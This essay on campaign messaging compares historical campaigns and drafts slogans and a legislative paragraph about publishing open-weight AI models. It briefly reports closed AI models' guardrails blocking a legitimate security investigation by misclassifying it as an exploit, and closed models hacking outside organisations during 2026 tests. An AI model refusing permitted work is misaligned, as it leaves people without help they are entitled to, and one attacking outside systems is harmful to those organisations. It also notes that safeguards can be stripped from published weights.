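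In January 1989 a man with a semi-automatic version of the AK-47 killed five children at a school in Stockton, California. Congress debated restrictions for several years and passed a ten-year ban in 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* explains the definition. The law banned some guns by name, including the Colt AR-15. It banned any other semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

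- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that stuck out below the gun's action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

Suppose a rifle has a detachable magazine, a pistol grip and a flash suppressor. The law bans it because the grip and the suppressor are two features from the list. If the manufacturer leaves off the flash suppressor, the rifle becomes legal and still fires the same ammunition just as fast.

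Gun manufacturers responded to the 1994 federal assault weapons ban by selling close copies of banned guns. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, describe how Intratec replaced its banned TEC-9 pistol with a nearly identical AB-10, short for "after ban". An earlier draft of the law would have covered "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped those words while trying to win wider support. Sugarmann had warned in 1988 that arms manufacturers were expert at following the letter of a law and evading its intent. On the day the ban expired, the Violence Policy Center (2004) said that the industry had "made a mockery" of it and estimated that companies had produced more than a million assault weapons since 1994. The Center believed that merely renewing the law would have done little to stop them.

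The law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Koper and colleagues consider a large magazine arguably the most important working feature of most assault weapons, and note that media coverage often overlooked this part of the law. Before the ban, most studies found assault weapons in about 2% of gun crimes, while guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime. After the ban, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied. But in the places with figures on magazines, criminals used other guns with large magazines as much as before or more, at least until the late 1990s. The law had exempted tens of millions of existing magazines. Koper and colleagues thought it was too early for a final verdict and expected any effect on gun violence from renewing the ban to be "small at best".

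Supporters of a ban judge it more favourably. Giffords' *Assault Weapons* says researchers have shown the ban prevented mass shootings despite the gaps manufacturers exploited. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2004 evaluation, since mass shootings are a very small part of gun crime and involve these weapons more often than other gun crimes do.

The main problem with this campaign's message was that it drew attention to what a gun looks like rather than what it can do. "No magazines over ten rounds" is as short as "ban assault weapons" and avoids that problem, but people would probably have found it less frightening, and Sugarmann was counting on the fear.

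### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft to carry them. Anyone could understand the freeze, but few voters could follow the separate ceilings that existing arms control treaties set for different kinds of launcher.

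The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. Large majorities supported it in polls, but support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat.

Opponents therefore concentrated on verification. Governments could count missile silos from satellite images and detect most underground tests with seismic stations, but they could not tell from orbit how many warheads a factory was making. Supporters replied that a complete halt is easier to check than a ceiling, since a single new missile would prove a violation. That argument works well for missiles in silos but poorly for warheads in storage. The Reagan administration also objected that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages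 in some weapons, a problem that better inspection could not have fixed.

The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 votes to 149, after weeks of amendments that let members with different aims vote for it. The resolution called for a "mutual and verifiable" freeze but did not bind the president. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate voted 58 to 40 in October to set a freeze proposal aside, so Congress never passed one.

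The slogan "freeze" gathered support much as campaigners hope "pause" will. However, politicians could endorse a freeze and still vote for the MX missile, because the campaign had no agreed text that the vote would obviously have breached. The movement may still have pushed Reagan towards negotiation. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and provided for on-site inspections, but the change of leadership in Moscow explains that treaty at least as well.

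### Cage-free eggs

Most American egg producers used to keep hens in small wire cages. Animal charities told the public that this was cruel, which people could understand without knowing about farming. But they asked companies for something much more exact, a promise to buy only cage-free eggs for a named market by a named year. This fits Tyler Johnston's argument that precision belongs in the negotiations.

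California voters have approved both a blunt and an exact measure on hen housing. Proposition 2, passed in 2008, required that hens have room to stand up, lie down, turn around and stretch their limbs, but gave no measurements. Some producers concluded that larger cages would comply, while the measure's sponsors insisted that it required cage-free housing. In 2018 the sponsors proposed Proposition 12, which specified floor space for each hen and explicitly required cage-free housing. About 63% of voters supported each measure. The votes were ten years apart and differed in many other ways, but there is no sign that the exact wording reduced support.

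Companies have a mixed record of keeping their cage-free promises. McDonald's promised in 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years, and announced in early 2024 that it had done so. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, replaced its original promise with a lower target, and Walmart also fell behind. By 2024 about 40% of American laying hens lived without cages, up from less than 10% a decade earlier, but companies would have needed roughly two-thirds of the flock to keep all their promises.

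Campaigners can also cite a more favorable figure from The Humane League, which negotiates such pledges. It has reported that companies worldwide kept about nine in ten of those that had fallen due. That figure counts a small restaurant chain as much as a supermarket giant, and it leaves out many American grocers, whose deadlines were 2025 or later. Both figures could be calculated only because the pledges named a product and a date, which a general promise to treat hens better would not have done.

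The term "cage-free" is accurate, but a shopper may still picture hens in a field when they actually live in a crowded barn. The charities could accept that misunderstanding more easily than Sugarmann's allies could accept theirs, because a mistaken shopper still buys the eggs the campaign wants people to buy.

### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won more than most of these groups while explaining less. In the mid-1980s most Europeans hardly knew what the technology was. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. By 2018 European farmers were planting less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

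Campaigners against GM food used slogans such as "Frankenfoods" to condemn every genetically modified crop, whatever the change to the plant. News events such as the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep also helped them, though neither had any logical connection with GM food.

In 2023 a participant in several AI protests reviewed this history for other AI campaigners. The reviewer concluded that even small protests can help to change policy, and advised campaigners to talk about injustice rather than probabilities. A slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" describes a risk but gives people nobody to be angry with, so the reviewer suggested blaming the executives who say AI might kill everyone and build it anyway. The reviewer was less confident about this advice, having spent only about ten hours on research into social movements, compared with 70 to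 80 on GM crops.

The review judged campaigns by whether protesters got the restrictions they wanted, and by that measure the slogan "Frankenfoods" worked very well. But scientists broadly agree that the approved GM crops are safe to eat, and when a reader complained that the review had not called the restrictions a mistake, the reviewer agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too heavily. A blunt campaign can succeed and still leave behind a policy that even a sympathetic observer regrets, which is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the GM campaign.

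The protesters also benefited from having allies in several national governments, including Green parties, and from individual countries' power to block decisions for the whole of Europe. The reviewer found no party in power that supported a pause in AI development and considered this a greater obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the risk.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

Campaigners sometimes defend an extreme demand by saying it makes a moderate one look reasonable. Researchers call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, but what they read about another group in the same movement varied.

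In experiments, when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands did not have this effect. Holly Elmore believes that calling for a pause makes people more willing to accept weaker safety measures. The experiments give little support to this belief, because "Pause AI" is a strong demand that its supporters usually make by peaceful and legal means. She could still be right, since the experiments measured support for groups and didn't cover AI.

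Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in earlier experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the protesters' own movement. A moderate group might benefit from a more radical group's road blockade, but would be unwise to organise one itself.

Evidence from real protests supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Surveys of about 1,400 people before and after the protests found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The researchers had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other news that week could have contributed to the rise.

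The GM review gives another example. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and the government later adopted a target of 2050. But ministers had asked their climate advisers to reconsider the country's target about two weeks before the group's public launch in October 2018. The protests can't have prompted that request, though they may have made the new target easier to adopt.

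### What the comparisons can't settle

On landmines and eggs, campaigners got much of what they asked for by combining a broad public message with an exact demand. Four campaigns are too few to support a general rule, and this section covers these four because people remember them and each involved a technical distinction. Many other groups must have paired a broad message with a careful demand and achieved nothing, but nobody wrote their history. A fair test would start from a list of campaigns drawn up by someone who didn't know how they ended.

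Each outcome also has several plausible causes. Maslen and Herby credit the mine treaty partly to a skilled chairman and to the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. The voting rules must also have helped, because only governments that had already endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote at the final conference, and two-thirds of them could settle a dispute. A reluctant power therefore had no veto. The 1994 gun law followed several mass shootings. Wording may also be a result of success as well as a cause, because a campaign that already has strong allies can more easily refuse exceptions.

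A ban on an object also works differently from a rule on how developers release software. An army has to make, store and lay mines, and inspectors can watch a government destroy its stockpile. A rule on model weights has to work before developers publish them. Mines also have hardly any peaceful use, while hospitals and researchers have good reasons to want open-weight models, so a demand to ban those models entirely would meet objections that the mine campaign never had to answer.

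The egg campaign is the closer comparison in one respect, because it asked a few large companies to change a practice by a certain date, and a campaign about model weights would also deal with only a few developers. But a grocer that misses its deadline can still switch to cage-free eggs the next year, while a developer that publishes a model after promising not to can't get the copies back.

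## How can a campaign word the difference between open and closed models?

Unlike campaigners against landmines and caged hens, who could use words everybody already knew, campaigners who worry about published model weights first have to decide what to call them. The most familiar name, "open source", is also used by a movement that many people admire.

### The names

Programmers used to call programs that anyone could study, change and share "free software", and newcomers assumed this meant the programs cost nothing. Christine Peterson, in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalls the usual reply, that it was free as in freedom and not "free as in beer". Having to explain this shifted the conversation from software to price.

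Peterson, who ran a technology think tank, came up with "open source software" in February 1998. A friend in public relations warned her that people had already overused the word "open", but she couldn't think of anything better. At a meeting that week an ally used the new term in passing instead of proposing it, and a few minutes later someone else did too. By mid-April the organisers of a "Freeware Summit" were calling it the "Open Source Summit". (A reader has since found a 1996 announcement with the phrase "open source code", so she may not have been the first.)

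The name "open source" worked better than years of explaining "free software", much as plain words worked better than pop-up definitions in the jargon experiment. But it also dropped the idea of freedom, which one of Peterson's readers regretted. Peterson says the only objection to "free software" was that it confused people, while the Open Source Initiative, which was set up to promote the new term, says in its history that the founders also wanted a label less tied to philosophy and politics.

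AI has also made the term "open source" unclear. The Open Source Initiative (2024) announced a definition of open source AI that October, after a year of consultation. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer therefore has to provide the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

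A model can fail the definition by withholding code or data information, or simply by having a licence that restricts use. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition passed EleutherAI's Pythia, AI2's OLMo and Google's T5, among others. They failed Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Meta's later licences also fell short. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* complains that they shut out people in the European Union, and accuses the company of "open washing".

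Some critics find the definition too lenient. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a model isn't open source if its developer withholds any of that data. The Open Source Initiative replies that nobody programs a model in that sense, and that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *open weights open source* thinks the definition asks for too much. The contributor would require only weights and fine-tuning code under an approved licence, and says most Chinese models meet that standard.

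In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers acknowledged that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested". They advised people not to call a model "open" without saying which parts the developer has released, and suggested four labels. The two most open labels require the training code as well as the weights. Of the other two, "open weights" means the weights have a true open-source licence, and "weights available" means their licence restricts how they can be used. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) applied the labels to 40 models that weren't closed. Half were "open weights" and half were "weights available", so none qualified for the two most open labels.

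If a campaign called for limits on "open-source AI" in the strict sense, the limits would apply to Pythia and OLMo, which RedMonk leaves out of its sample because they aren't competitive with the leading models. They would miss nearly everything the campaigners are worried about. "Open-weight" is a safer term, but if a bill used the G7's narrower meaning, a developer could avoid the bill by adding one restriction to its licence. A rule should describe the act of making weights available for anyone to download.

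Nobody seems to have tested what newcomers take these words to mean, so these are guesses. "Open source" probably suggests honesty and volunteers. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that open weights get "all the good press but far fewer advantages". "Open-weight" keeps the pleasant word "open" but adds "weight", which most people associate with how heavy something is. "Proliferation" will make some people think of nuclear weapons, while others will take it to mean only "spread". "Closed" could suggest either secrecy or security. Nolan writes that the big American companies keep their best models "locked behind closed doors", which sounds bad to listeners who want to see inside and good to those who fear what is in there.

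"Downloadable" is plainer than any of these, but millions of people have downloaded the ChatGPT app and may think they have the model on their phone. "An AI model that anyone can copy and change" is longer but harder to mistake for an app.

### Three comparisons

Product recalls are a natural comparison. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can write to the owners and repair the cars, whereas the publisher of a model has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The comparison also helps explain why a corrected version doesn't solve the problem, since a criminal doesn't want working safeguards the way a driver wants working brakes. However, a recalled car is defective, while an open-weight model can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks. Someone who sees the danger as a defect will demand better quality control before release, or compensation afterwards, and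 may see no reason to withhold a well-made model.

Published weights are like a published recipe in that anyone can copy and change them for free, and nobody can unpublish them. But the recipe for a model is its training code and data, which developers usually keep private. The weights are closer to a finished dish that anyone can duplicate. A cook also needs ingredients and skill, while someone who downloads a model mainly needs a computer that can run it. The comparison therefore understates how much the publisher has given away. It could also backfire, because most people think of publishing a recipe as free speech and would object to a ban.

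Comparing open models to the spread of nuclear weapons conveys that the worry is serious and that each additional holder adds danger, but most of the rest of the comparison is misleading. Bombs need scarce materials that inspectors can look for, while copying a model's weights leaves nothing to inspect. Open-weight models also have everyday uses, which bombs don't. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists "faulty analogies between AI and nuclear weapons" among the complaints that researchers concerned with AI's present harms make about those concerned with extinction. A campaign that uses this comparison will spend time defending it.

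The nuclear comparison also leads people towards the wrong policy. Non-proliferation mostly means stopping other countries from getting what a few already have, so a listener might demand export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks such controls can still help at certain points in the supply chain, but developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. An opponent could also object that the nuclear treaty lets the great powers keep their bombs, and ask which companies would have the same privilege with AI.

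In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos offered a more everyday comparison, likening a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home and do what you want with it. This explains access better than the other three comparisons do, but it doesn't show that an open model can be copied, because a helper can't go home with more than one person at once.

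To explain that a release is irreversible, a campaign can say literally that "nobody can recall the copies", which is as short as any of these comparisons and has none of their faults.

### One demand at four lengths

Suppose a campaign wants developers to withhold the weights of models above a stated danger level. This example is partly hypothetical. Astral Codex Ten reported in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral on open weights, and could name none whose activism centred on them.

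Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have no commonly adopted standard for when to publish, so the campaign has to choose the level itself. Here a model is above the level if it would seriously help someone without expert training make a biological weapon or hack a hospital.

The obvious placard is "Don't release dangerous AI", but "release" also covers chatbots that run on a company's own computers. "Don't give away dangerous AI" repeats the mistake of "free software", since some people would conclude that the company ought to charge for it. A better version is:

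> Don't make dangerous AI downloadable

This wording leaves out the reason for the demand, the danger level, and who would decide whether a model is above it, but it accurately states what the campaign wants. The most likely misreading is that "downloadable" refers to apps. Someone who read it that way would demand that Apple and Google remove chatbots from their app stores, which would not affect published weights.

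Thirty words leave room for the reason and the level:

> When a company publishes an AI model for download, nobody can recall the copies. Companies shouldn't publish models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or hack hospitals.

The first sentence is true, and the second states the demand fairly accurately, though it leaves out the condition about expert training. The most important fact missing is that people can remove a model's safeguards. A reader who has seen a chatbot refuse a dangerous request may think that a model that refuses can't "seriously help" anybody. That reader would demand stronger refusals and be satisfied when the company promised them, and the company could then publish the model.

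A minute of speech can deal with that. The following is 146 words long:

> You probably use AI through an app. The AI runs on the company's computers, so the company can block a criminal or switch the AI off. Some companies also publish the AI itself, as a file that anyone can copy and change. That helps hospitals keep patients' records in the building, and it helps researchers. But people can remove the safeguards from their copies, and nobody can recall those copies. So before a company publishes an AI model, we want independent testers to remove the safeguards and see what it can do. If it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or hack a hospital, the company shouldn't publish it. Companies could still publish all other models. Keeping a model on the company's computers doesn't make it safe. In 2026, models like that hacked outside organisations during tests, so they need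 rules too.

The speech leaves out who the testers would be, how much help counts as serious, and what would happen to models published abroad. Its factual claims are true, but "everything else" could mislead people about current models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in September that the open-weight GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. If the campaign agrees, its limit would have applied to a model that people are already using, and a speaker should be ready to say so.

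People are most likely to remember the part of the speech about testing, which most of them already favour. A listener who remembered only that part would demand tests for every AI model, but would not object to a programme that tested them all and then let companies publish whatever they liked.

For a legislator, the campaign needs a paragraph whose wording would survive a hostile lawyer:

> The developer of a highly capable general-purpose AI model should not publish its weights, under any licence, until independent testers have found that the model falls below a stated danger level. A model is above that level if it would give a person without expert training substantially more help in making a biological weapon, or in disabling a hospital's computer systems, than was publicly available when the rule took effect. Testers should first remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it, as anyone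 with the weights could. The rule should not require developers to control copies that other people hold. It should let developers share restricted weights with approved researchers under secure conditions and publish models below the level. Separate rules should cover dangerous models that developers keep on their own computers.

Several phrases address problems that have already come up. "Under any licence" closes the loophole in the G7's labels. "Until independent testers have found" puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas "if testers find" would let an untested model through. The sentence about other people's copies rules out a kill switch, which was a persistent problem for SB 1047.

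Petropoulos and colleagues objected that under OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, each new release raises the baseline for the next one. The fixed starting date avoids this problem. But if a foreign company publishes a dangerous model anyway, the rule would stop a domestic company from publishing an equally capable one, even when that would add little danger.

The paragraph leaves out penalties, who pays the testers, and any number for "substantial". The most likely misreading is that the bill opposes open source. A legislator who believed that would demand an exemption for "open-source AI". Under the strict definition, this would exempt a few research models, but as Meta and much of the press use the term, it would exempt every model the rule is meant to cover.

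### The same exercise for the other side

A campaign that defends open release faces the same difficulties. Writers have often made its case in plain language. In MIT Technology Review, the philosopher Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open release is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Astral Codex Ten compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who only rent it to serfs. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* warns that a country relying on one foreign supplier could lose its AI overnight.

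| Length | Wording | Left out | Likeliest misreading, and the demand that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placard | "Let people run their own AI" | That criminals can run it too | "Own" means a personal account. Demand: cheaper chatbots |
| 30 words | "People can run, study and adapt a downloaded AI model, and no company can take it away. Criminals can do this too, but a ban would cost everyone else more." | That nobody can recall the copies or add safeguards to them | "Study" means that nothing is secret. Demand: publication of all training data |
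| One minute | Adds that hospitals can keep their data, that small countries needn't depend on a foreign company, and that defenders need strong models, then admits that copies can't be recalled | How dangerous a model would have to be before the campaign opposed its release | Open models are safer. Demand: that companies publish every model |
| Legislator | "No rule should stop a developer from publishing weights unless independent testers have shown that the model adds a serious danger to what people can already get." | Who pays for the tests, and what happens to a model nobody has tested | Open models need no testing. Demand: an exemption from all tests |

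The placard is true for people with suitable hardware, and small models do run on a laptop. Nobody has measured whether a ban would harm everyone else more, as the 30-word version claims, so an honest speaker would say "we think". The admission in the one-minute version need not weaken the argument. The Hindustan Times concedes that nobody can recall released weights or add guardrails to them later, and still argues for keeping open release possible.

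The dispute between the two campaigns can be narrow, although their placards make them sound like opposites. In the paragraphs for legislators, both campaigns accept independent testing and a danger level. They disagree about what should happen to an untested model and whether to compare it with what is available now or with what was available on a fixed date.

### Checking the wording against 2026

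Wording that seemed accurate in 2023 may not be accurate now. A campaign against open release could once have said "keep AI under lock and key" without anybody thinking of a counterexample. Now opponents can point to the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models in the summer of 2026. The last two sentences of the one-minute speech are there for this reason.

The slogan "Open models help attackers" is true, but it omits that they can also help victims, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. CBS News reports that guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, had blocked the company's investigation because they misclassified it as an attempted exploit.

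In another case from 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported the accounts. It could do this because the model ran on its own systems. The campaign can cite this case to show that the developer of a closed model can act after discovering misuse, but not to show that closed models prevent misuse, because these people were using a closed model.

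These lines come close to each other in length but not in accuracy:

- "Closed AI is safe AI" is false.
- "Companies can control closed AI" is too strong, since some of them lost control of it for a time.
- "A company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall a published one" is true, provided the listener hears "can" and doesn't take it for "will".

The last line also depends on the company keeping its file secure. If thieves copied a closed model's weights and put them online, the model would be as hard to recall as an open one.

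### Testing whether people understand

The misreadings above are all guesses by someone who already knows the subject, and the Meta protest showed how often such guesses fail. A campaign can check them by showing its message to people who don't know the subject, taking it away, and asking them to explain in their own words what the campaign wants companies to stop doing. It can then give them a list of examples and ask which ones the campaign would forbid.

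1. A company offers a powerful chatbot through a website.
2. A company publishes a small translation model for anyone to download.
3. A company publishes a model that testers say would help an amateur make a biological weapon.
4. A company keeps such a model on its own computers and uses it there.

The demand in the worked example forbids only the third. Someone who picks the first probably read the message as a general attack on AI, and someone who picks the fourth may think the campaign wants to stop such models from existing. A person guessing yes or no at random would get all four right one time in sixteen. The campaign should write down what counts as a correct restatement before it sees any answers, and the markers shouldn't know which wording each respondent saw.

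A campaign can discover misreadings by testing a message on twenty people outside a supermarket. If one person in ten misreads the message in a particular way, the chance that at least one of the twenty will do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty people are far too few to show that one wording is clearer than another.

For that, the campaign has to assign people at random to the two wordings and compare the shares who answer correctly. The number needed in each group is roughly:

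*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who understand the old and the new wording. Setting *a* to 1.96 gives a significance level of 5%, so if the wordings were equally clear, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. Setting *b* to 0.84 gives a power of 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five.

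Suppose the campaign hopes to raise understanding from 50% to 60%. The first part of the formula is 2.8², or 7.84. The part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24, or 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. That gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384 people in each group. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so the campaign needs about 390 per group, or 780 altogether.

A test of two wordings needs about 90 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, but nearly 1,600 per group to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. A small campaign with little money should therefore test wordings that differ a lot, such as one with the word "weights" and one without it, and use judgement to choose between "publish" and "release".

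The test should count anyone who restates the demand correctly as having understood it, even if they then say they oppose it. Otherwise the campaign will choose the most persuasive wording and believe it has chosen the clearest.
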